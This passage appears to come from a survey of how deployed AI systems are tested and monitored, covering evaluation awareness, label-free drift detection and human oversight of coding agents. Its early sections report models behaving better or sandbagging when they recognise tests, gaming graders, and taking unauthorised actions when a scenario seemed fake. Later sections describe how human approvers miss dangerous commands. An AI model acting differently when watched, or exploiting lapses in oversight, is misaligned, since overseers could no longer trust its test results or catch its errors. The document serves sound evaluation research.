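Some test results have already become unusable because models recognised that they were being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model often said it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

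### How much recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves. The most direct way to check is to tell the model that it is being tested. *HarvestBench* (2026) did this with a game that measures whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals. When researchers told Claude Sonnet that it was being evaluated, the share of animals it killed fell from 19% to 10%. Claude Haiku showed no significant change. The effect was much larger when the researchers added that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, with both models killing fewer than 1%.

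*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that models distorted information less and took fewer risky paths when told about an evaluation, but they also underperformed slightly more on tasks where they should have done their best. A test could therefore make a model look both safer and less capable than it is in use. Mentioning that someone would check the information had no consistent effect.

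Other experiments alter the model's reasoning instead of its instructions, and their results conflict. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing remarks about being tested. Knecht and colleagues found that such changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. These studies altered only what the models wrote, so the models may have recognised the test whether or not the remarks were there.

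In 200 scenarios, Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested by weakening three patterns of internal activity associated with it. Weakening one of them clearly made the model mention tests less and misbehave modestly more. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. However, weakening unrelated patterns sometimes changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may come from the interference rather than the loss of awareness.

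The same system card describes a milder version of the absent supervisor problem. During training on some programming tasks, the model's internal activity often represented the grader. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, the model did less of what the graders seemed to reward, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The activity was also much rarer in real use. But when Anthropic made training prompts look more like real use, the behaviours the graders seemed to reward became less common even though awareness of the grader fell only modestly. Some of the difference between training and use was therefore ordinary distribution shift, which can occur without the model recognising a grader.

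A model that recognises a test can behave well or badly in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both outcomes, mostly in transcripts from an early version of the model that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some cases, the model's internal activity indicated that it had taken the scene for a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, it apparently thought the scene was fake and took an unauthorised action. If a model is careless because it believes nothing is real, the test will overstate the harm it would do in use.

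Those who still trust such tests have two main arguments. The first is that Anthropic says its earlier models' behaviour in use has broadly matched what its tests led it to expect. It also reports only modest effects of awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors. The second is that, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, argues, an unusual task that makes a model suspicious in a test would probably make it suspicious in real use too, so the test still represents real use. This argument applies only to suspicion caused by the task itself. A simulated tool that returns implausible results would reveal the test, and that clue would be absent in real use.

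Anthropic accepts a version of the second argument but says it can't yet confirm this because it lacks a reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes. The evidence so far is also weaker for rare situations than for common ones. Current evidence suggests that recognition is common and its average effect on behaviour is often small, but its effect on a particular behaviour can be large, as it was for Claude Sonnet in the game.

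### When checks represent unchecked work

Suppose the shop picks 100 of each day's 10,000 requests at random and tags them "for review" before the assistant decides. If the assistant has learned to take more care with tagged requests, it might get 2% of them wrong and 10% of the rest. Staff will find about 2 errors a day and estimate a daily total of 200, when the true total is about 2 + 990 = 992. After 30 days and 3,000 checks, their estimate of 2% will be more precise, but the error rate on the other 99% of requests will still be 10%.

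Random selection makes the checked requests similar to the unchecked ones. For the assistant's behaviour to be similar too, nothing it can read before it decides may reveal which requests staff will check. Let c be its error rate when a request looks to it like a check, and u its error rate otherwise. Let h be the share of checked requests that look like checks, and f the share of unchecked requests that do. Then the error rate is

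hc + (1 − h)u

on checked requests and

fc + (1 − f)u

on unchecked ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives the amount by which the checks understate the errors:

(h − f)(u − c).

With c = 2% and u = 10%, this gives:

| What the assistant can tell | h | f | Errors found by checks | Errors in unchecked work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a tag | 100% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Guesses well from other signs | 99% | 5% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
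| Can only guess at random | 5% | 5% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The gap disappears if the assistant can't tell which requests staff will check (h = f) or if knowing this makes no difference to its decisions (u = c). The shop can control the first condition, for example by holding the lottery after the assistant has decided. Staff must also avoid giving less obvious clues, such as by checking only requests that arrive in office hours or through a test account. The assistant can still know that staff check 1 request in 100, because that rate applies equally to every request.

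Tests before release seldom meet the first condition. The second row uses roughly the rates at which GPT-5.2, when asked directly, identified tests and mistook real conversations for tests. For a model that recognises tests this well, the accuracy of the results depends almost entirely on the second condition, on which the experiments disagree.

Hidden checks make the measured error rate representative, but not necessarily low. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as a constant incentive to behave as if the supervisor were always there. If the agent in the grid couldn't see the supervisor, it would lose 15 points on average by stepping on the tile, more than the 4 points it saves, so it would do best to take the long route every time. If the supervisor were present in only 1 episode in 100, the average loss would be 0.3 points, and the agent would do best to take the shortcut every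 time. Inspections this rare wouldn't change its behaviour, but each one would reveal the shortcut.

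## Detecting a decline without correct answers to compare

Labels are often late as well as scarce. In fraud detection, the true outcome usually takes 30 to 180 days to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Meanwhile, a deployed system produces plenty of unlabelled data, including every request, every decision and often a confidence score. Researchers have developed many ways to estimate from this data whether a system has got worse. Each relies on an assumption about how the world has changed, because the task is impossible without one.

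### Why some declines are undetectable

Suppose half of a shop's refund requests ask for money back on the original card and half ask for a gift card. At first, all the card refund requests are honest and all the gift card requests are fraudulent, and the shop's AI assistant approves the card refunds and refuses the gift cards. Then the fraudsters notice which requests succeed and start asking for card refunds, and at the same time a bonus offer leads honest customers to choose gift cards. Each option still accounts for half of the requests, but the assistant's error rate has gone from 0% to 100%.

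No test on unlabelled data can reveal this:

1. Such a test uses only the requests and the assistant's outputs.
2. The requests look the same as before, and an unchanged assistant responds to them in the same way.
3. The test therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm before and after the reversal. If it gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days, it will raise an alarm on 5% of the days when every decision is wrong.

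Any estimate of the error rate from these data must also be at least 50 percentage points out in one of the two situations.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on those inputs. The assumptions about the shift must also leave only one possible set of right answers, so no single method works for every kind of shift.

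Whether the estimated error rate rises or falls can depend on the assumption. Suppose half of all claims in the pilot are valid, customers attach a photo to 90% of valid claims and 30% of invalid ones, and the assistant approves every claim with a photo. It gets 20% of decisions wrong. After launch, the share of claims with photos rises from 60% to 78%. If claims with photos and claims without them are each as likely to be valid as before (covariate shift), the error rate rises to about 22%. If more claims are now valid but customers attach photos to valid and invalid claims at the same rates as before (label shift), the error rate falls to 14%.

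Solozobov used records of 1.37 million loans to test four standard monitors, which tracked the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence. When the experiment changed only the outcomes, the monitors' readings stayed the same. This was certain in advance, since none of the monitors uses outcomes, but a lender running all four would have had no warning of the change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the more general point that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the right answers only if the inputs change too.

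### Comparing old and new inputs

The simplest monitors compare recent inputs with those from training or testing. They are reliable only if harmful changes alter the inputs and harmless ones mostly don't.

A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's old share pᵢ with its new share qᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

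Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as a warning. In the earlier example, where long requests rose from 10% to 60% of the total and short ones made up the rest, the PSI is 1.30. The warning would be correct, because the assistant was worse at long requests. But if it handled both lengths equally well, the PSI would still be 1.30 even though its performance had not declined. In the gift-card example, the PSI would be zero.

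*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) attributes the false alarms to these tests leaving out the model. They respond to any change in the data, even if it doesn't affect the model's decisions.

Large samples make this worse. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of requests below each amount of money. With 300,000 requests in each of two months, a gap of about 0.35 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. In the loan records, ordinary change over 11 years pushed a combined warning score to its maximum in the later periods.

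In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared collections of prompts using MAUVE, a score based on numerical representations of the texts. The score is near 1 when two collections are alike and near 0 when they are very different. They trained three language models on real prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on matching prompts.

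| What differed | Average MAUVE | Lost to the matched model | Beat the matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples of the prompts scored 0.96. Across time, the prompts and the results both diverged further as the gap between training and testing grew, so the measure was somewhat informative. But it did not show how much a shift would affect the results. Prompts from different user groups were far more alike than prompts from different places, yet the models lost almost equally often in both cases. The time results aren't directly comparable with the others, because the matched models in that test had also trained on the earlier prompts. The losses come from head-to-head comparisons, so 88% doesn't mean accuracy fell by 88%.

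### Estimating errors from confidence

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. If those scores were reliable, a model with an average confidence of 90% would be right 90% of the time. But models are often overconfident, and using old data to adjust their scores rarely makes them reliable on new data.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the scores only to rank cases. For the shop, it would work like this:

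1. Take 1,000 pilot requests with known answers, of which the assistant got 100 wrong, or 10%.
2. Find the cut-off that leaves 100 of those requests below it. Suppose this is a confidence of 0.80.
3. Keep the same cut-off and apply it to a later day's 10,000 requests. Suppose 2,500 of them fall below it.
4. Estimate the new error rate as 25%.

The 100 pilot requests below the cut-off need not be the 100 mistakes. Perhaps 60 of them were wrong and the other 40 mistakes were above it. The two numbers still match because 40 correct decisions were below. In general,

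error rate − share below the cut-off = share wrong but above it − share right but below it.

The cut-off makes the right-hand side zero in the pilot, meaning that confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers are equally common. ATC relies on the two remaining equally common after the pilot.

This balance breaks down when a model is overconfident on new kinds of cases. Suppose the shop adds travel bookings, and the assistant applies the rules for clothes to them with 99% confidence. If only 5% of all requests now fall below the cut-off, ATC estimates an error rate of 5%, even if the true rate is 25%, and the shop would think the assistant had improved. Overconfidence does less harm when it affects old and new cases alike, because the cut-off is then set higher.

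Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they had adjusted the confidence scores on old data:

| Test | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
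| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but its errors grew when a familiar category contained new subtypes, such as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog was tested on others. A shop that adds new products is in a similar position. If its estimate is typically off by 18 points, the shop can't tell whether an error rate has risen from 10% to 25%.

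The researchers also studied a simple model with one reliable feature and one that only happened to correlate with the right answer. They proved that ATC is accurate if only the second feature's correlation with the answer changes. If the reliable feature's range of values also narrows, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Disagreement between models

D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed disagreed much more on unfamiliar photographs than on ordinary ones. Monitors can use such disagreement as a warning. If two assistants make different yes-or-no decisions on 30% of requests, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those requests, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. This is true however the requests have changed. But to conclude that the assistants are right when they agree, monitors must assume that the two don't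 make the same mistakes.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate neural networks' accuracy on new data from how often they agree with each other. It plots how often pairs of networks agree on old data against how often they agree on new data. On many datasets the points form a line, and plotting the networks' accuracy on old and new data gives almost the same line. If pairs that agree 90% of the time on old data agree 76% of the time on new data, a network with 90% accuracy on old data should have about 76% accuracy on new data. The paper doesn't claim that this always holds, but developers can at least check without labels whether the agreement points form a line.

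Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a disagreement monitor called D3M, which raises an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. It works in three stages:

1. In training, the network learns a range of plausible settings for its last layer instead of a single one. Its official answer is the average over that range.
2. In calibration, D3M takes a batch of old inputs, samples many alternative versions of the network, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the official answers. It repeats this for many batches.
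3. In deployment, D3M does the same with a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from calibration.

If the inputs haven't changed, the method gives a false alarm about 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also proved a limit on false alarms for an idealised version that makes yes-or-no decisions. When a shift creates no extra disagreement among models that do well on the old data, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen target rate plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

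The idealised version can detect a decline only if the highest disagreement among those models is greater on new inputs than on old ones. Otherwise the chance of an alarm is only of the order of the false-alarm rate, however many new inputs arrive. This failure is more likely when the original model is poor, because many alternatives then match its performance while disagreeing with it even on old inputs. The link between disagreement and real errors also depends on the right answer to each input staying the same, so D3M would miss the gift-card reversal.

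The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where the model's accuracy was known to have fallen. With 50 new cases and a false-alarm level of 10%, the methods detected the fall this often:

| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Camelyon17 tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
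| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The input test was nearly perfect on the heart records but almost useless on CIFAR-10.1, where the photographs had changed only subtly. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data and must train more models during deployment. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart records. In a test on hospital records, a model trained on pre-2018 data stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods.

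Large pretrained models are less suited to this approach because copies adapted from the same model tend to be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that only one way of varying the copies, starting the final layer from different random values, reliably made them different enough. Models pretrained on different data could also work.

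Separately developed models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so agreement may become weaker evidence of correctness as models improve.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes combining the deployed model's predictions with those of an outside foundation model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measuring how well the deployed model agrees with the combined predictions. This method improved performance estimates across a range of datasets, but it relies on the outside model being right where the deployed one is confidently wrong.

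### Following gradual change step by step

When the world changes slowly, comparing today's requests directly with last year's may discard useful information. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) introduces IUPM, a method that matches each batch of inputs with the one before it. IUPM starts from a labelled batch and matches cases using optimal transport, which pairs them so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Each new case takes its estimated label from its match in the previous batch, which got its label from the batch before that. The monitor then compares the model's answers with these estimated labels.

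IUPM relies on similar cases in successive batches having similar right answers. This allows for some concept shift. In one test, two crescent-shaped groups of points rotated by 2 degrees per step until each had moved into areas the other had occupied. Matching directly with the original batch then assigned many points to the wrong group, while matching step by step could track the groups. But if the right answers reverse from one batch to the next, IUPM will carry over the old ones.

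Small errors also accumulate. The theoretical limit on the error of the estimate is

Σᵢ Lᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the distance between successive batches of inputs and Lᵢ is how quickly the right answer can change with distance. If each month adds at most half a percentage point, the estimate could be 6 points out after a year.

For a neural network on the rotating crescents, IUPM's estimates of accuracy were off by 10 points on average, compared with 23 for direct matching and 37 for ATC. On handwritten digits that gradually turned upside down, the errors were 10, 22 and 48 points, respectively. IUPM's advantage was much smaller on photographs with seven kinds of gradual distortion, where it was off by 5.4 points on average and ATC by 6.6. ATC did better than IUPM when the photographs were rotated. On one toy dataset, IUPM was still off by about 30 points.

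The most realistic test used American school yearbooks. Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify students as male or female using portraits from 1930 to 1934, then tested it on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Its accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, dropped sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. The researchers suggest the drop occurred because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. IUPM was the only method tested that tracked the drop, but it needed some new labels to track the recovery. Its uncertainty rises when a new case inherits conflicting labels, which indicates when new labels are needed.

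### Changes in which features drive the output

A monitor can also track feature attributions, which divide each of a model's predictions among its input features. One standard method, Shapley values, gives each feature its average effect on the prediction as features are added in different orders. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, defines explanation shift as a difference between the attributions for training data and those for new data. A detector then tests whether the two sets of attributions can be told apart.

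Suppose the assistant's score for a claim depends on its amount and the customer's record, but not on the time of day. If customers start to shop at night, an input test may raise an alarm, but the attribution for time stays at zero. If claims get larger while customers' records improve, the two effects may cancel out in the average score, but the attributions would still change and alert the shop.

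Monitoring attributions ties the alarm more closely to the model than an input test does. The assumption is that a harmful change alters which features drive the decisions, and that such changes are usually worth investigating. The alarm doesn't show whether the new decisions are right. In the gift-card example, the assistant would rely on the payment method exactly as before, so its attributions would not change either.

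### When the data pipeline fails too

A change in recorded inputs may not correspond to any change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to link users to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, in which case the users are no more likely to leave than before.

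The right way to estimate the model's performance depends on why the data changed. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, suits a change in the users. Matching new cases to old ones and keeping the old labels suits a recording fault. The researchers simulated each cause separately and both together, then measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's warnings that are right with the share of departures it catches.

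| Cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With both causes present, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method.

One way to detect a decline without current labels is to recreate current conditions in old labelled data. The software logs details of its operation, such as which links failed and how old each stored figure was. The monitor applies the same faults to the old cases, then reweights them to match current cases on features that the faults didn't affect. It then runs the model on the altered cases and scores it against their known labels. This method assumes that engineers have identified the faults, and that cases with similar unaffected features have the same mix of other features and outcomes as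 before.

When fields went missing from the subscriber data, the combined method's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for matching and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing fields, assuming no change was slightly better, with an error of 2.9 points against 3.4 for the combined method.

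The method also undoes one simulated fault at a time to estimate which repair would help most. In a 12-week example where labels took 37 days to arrive, a failed link affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would barely have improved the model. In week 9, the method correctly identified a currency error as the most valuable fault to fix. But it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults had caused it, and the researchers did not establish what had.

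### Language models and agents

Most of these methods were built for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and language models have mainly been tested in that role. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on a small language model that classified reviews and comments, and the later work on agreement included language benchmarks. D3M and IUPM have been tested only on images and tables of data, and Leest and colleagues used only tables.

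Confidence and disagreement are both harder to measure when answers are open-ended. Two correct explanations of a refund decision may share few words, so a monitor that compares them word for word will report a disagreement. The probability a language model assigns to its next word measures how likely that wording is, rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

The right answer may depend on information that isn't in the text. For example, two customers might write identical messages about orders bought under different terms. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that changes in such missing variables can bias estimates of performance. Instead of a single figure, it offers a bound that allows for them.

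None of these experiments tested an agent. Agents pose a further problem because their actions affect what they encounter next. A change in an agent's inputs could therefore come from a change in the world, a change in its own behaviour or a longer task.

Developers can have another language model judge the answers, as Seegmiller and Preum did with GPT-4o, but its judgments are a proxy for correctness, and it may make the same mistakes as the first model. Software can also check rules that hold whatever the right answer is. For example, a refund should never exceed the price paid, and an assistant should make the same decision when a customer rewords a request. Breaking one of these rules is a definite fault, but an assistant can follow all of them and still refuse valid claims.

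Replaying old cases with known answers can reveal changes in the system itself, such as a faulty update. The gift-card argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to an assistant that stays the same. The replay must use the same servers, instructions and length of context as real work, or it may miss faults like those in Claude. The model must also be unable to recognise the replay as a test. Someone still has to judge new cases to find out whether the right answers have changed, because the old answers can't show this.

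## What a small number of human checks can show

Much of the evidence on how closely people check AI systems comes from programming agents. Many of these ask permission before running a command or changing a file, so their makers can count how often users approve, object or step in.

### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

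Anthropic takes this as a sign that users are directing their attention better, watching for trouble instead of approving every step. It also acknowledges other explanations, such as that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users start with automatic approval switched off. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. Users most often interrupted to add missing context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

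The less favourable reading is that people take less care over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone can't show carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

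A better test is how many dangerous actions people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates come from different people. Testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users.

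People catch more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though players knew the game was a test and about 34% of the commands were threats. Threats are much rarer in real use, so users have less reason to look for them.

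Anthropic was reporting on its own product in both studies, and it used the August results to justify making its automated checker the default. In February it emphasised that users actively monitor, and in August that they approve by reflex. Both could be true if users pay attention to plans and results but approve individual commands with little thought.

Independent evidence also suggests, though less directly, that reviewers become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

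Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. But they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents had improved.

Even careful reviewers may check only part of an agent's work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. A code review won't reveal that an agent read a password, because reading it leaves no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% approved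 actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The sample was not representative, and the answers describe what developers believe they do.

Approval prompts sometimes don't give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. This suggests that more attention from users would not have prevented all of the damage, though the reports can't show how often such damage happens.

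Approvals are weak evidence that an action was right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and warns against treating it as a preference for the same decision in future. A developer who trains an agent on approvals would teach it that most commands people hadn't read were good.

### What 100 checks a day can detect

A planned audit avoids some of these problems by giving staff a small random sample and time to judge it. Suppose the shop's staff still check 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily refund decisions and judge each one correctly, and the assistant can't tell which requests they will check.

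If the error rate rises from a known baseline p₀ to p₁, the number of checks needed to detect the rise is about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise. From a baseline of 2%, the formula gives:

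| New error rate | Checks needed | Days at 100 a day | Extra wrong decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 480 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 1,750 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 2.5% | 6,600 | 66 | 3,300 |

If a shop doesn't know its baseline error rate and has to compare two periods, it needs about 1,140 checks in each period to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Even then, the test has a one in five chance of missing the rise. Halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the number of checks needed, so a small rise can do more total damage than a large one before staff detect it.

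These figures also assume that the whole sample is relevant. If only kettle claims are affected, and they make up 1% of requests, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% among them would take about 480 days.

Rare, serious harms are harder still. Suppose staff want to know how often the assistant reveals one customer's bank details to another, and they find no case in n checks. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

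3/n.

After one day without a case, the shop can rule out only rates above about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean checks, which take 300 days. The assistant makes 3 million decisions in that time, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it would reveal bank details 300 times. If staff find a single case, they need about 47,000 checks in total to rule out the same rate. These figures hold only if the assistant doesn't change. If the shop replaces it every month and restarts the count, it will never have more than 3,000 checks of any one version.

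Mistakes by the checkers weaken these conclusions further. If staff caught only 13.6% of serious harms, as the testers did with dangerous commands, 30,000 checks that found no serious harm would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,360. Staff who become less careful can also miss a decline in the assistant's performance. For example, if the assistant's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the share of errors that staff notice falls from 80% to 40%, they will report an error rate of 1.6% both before and after.

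### Choosing which decisions to check

Staff can learn more from the same number of checks by focusing on cases where errors are likely. Suppose the assistant is unsure about 1,000 of the day's requests and gets 160 of them wrong. It gets only 40 of the other 9,000 wrong, so its overall error rate is 2%.

The best division of 100 checks is then about 38 from the uncertain group and 62 from the rest. Staff would find about 6 errors on average, but reporting a 6% error rate would be wrong because they checked more heavily where errors were common. Each error in the uncertain group should count for 1,000/38, or about 26 requests, and each error in the other group for 9,000/62, or about 145. With these weights, the estimates average the true 2%.

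The general estimate is

(1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the checked cases, N is the total number of requests, eᵢ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and πᵢ is the chance that staff would pick that request. In this example, the 100 chosen checks are as precise as about 210 random ones.

Researchers call choosing cases for this purpose active testing. According to Koebler and colleagues' summary of this work, Sawade and colleagues used importance sampling to set each case's chance of being chosen, while Kossen and colleagues used a second model to predict which cases would contribute most to the estimate. Koebler and colleagues themselves collect labels only when their method's uncertainty passes a threshold, then pick the cases that contribute most to that uncertainty. They report that this worked better than other ways of choosing, but for unlabelled cases it relies on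 their assumption that change is gradual.

Reweighting needs no such assumption, as long as every request has some chance of being checked. But it gives large weights to confident mistakes. If the assistant starts to mishandle travel bookings with high confidence, each mishandled booking that staff find will move the estimate by 145 requests, and the estimate will vary much more from day to day.

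### Correcting an automated judge

The shop could have another AI model judge all 10,000 decisions, but the average score may be wrong even with that many decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge would give a system with 50% accuracy a score of 60%, and a system with 90% accuracy a score of 84%. If the second system's accuracy fell to 80%, its score would drop by only 6 points, to 78%. The shop can correct the scores if it knows the judge's two error rates, which it can estimate from cases that people have also judged.

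*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct way to combine a few trusted labels with many automated predictions. Suppose the judge flags 5.1% of the day's decisions as wrong. Staff check 100 of those decisions and find 5 wrong, but the judge flagged 7 of the same 100, so it overstated the error rate by 2 percentage points. Subtracting those 2 points from 5.1% gives an estimate of 3.1%. This is lower than the 5% staff found because the sample contained more flagged decisions than usual, and the method uses the judge's marks on the rest to adjust for that.

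Let Y be 1 when a decision is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let f(X) be the judge's mark for request X. With n checked requests and N others, written X̃, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ),

and its variance is

σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N,

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. The human checks alone have a variance of σ²(Y)/n. Because N is large, the method helps mainly when the judge's errors vary less than the outcomes themselves. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate.

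A bad judge can therefore make the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by multiplying every f in the estimate by a weight λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The data determine the best value. For a true error rate of 4%, 100 human checks combined with the judge's marks would be worth about this many checks without a judge:

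| Judge | Original method | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors, flags 0.5% of right decisions | 420 | 450 |
| Catches 80%, flags 2% | 140 | 190 |
| Catches 80%, flags 5% | 70 | 140 |

Most of the third judge's flags are false alarms because wrong decisions are so rare. Using this judge without a weight would waste 30 of the 100 checks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how the judge works, and their estimate is correct on average even if the judge is biased. But the basic method requires the checked and unchecked cases to come from the same distribution. Checking a random sample of today's requests meets this requirement, but relying on last month's checks may not. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes extensions for some kinds of shift. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that, when comparing models, a correction that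 suits one model's answers may not suit another's. If the shop updates its assistant, it should measure the judge's errors again.

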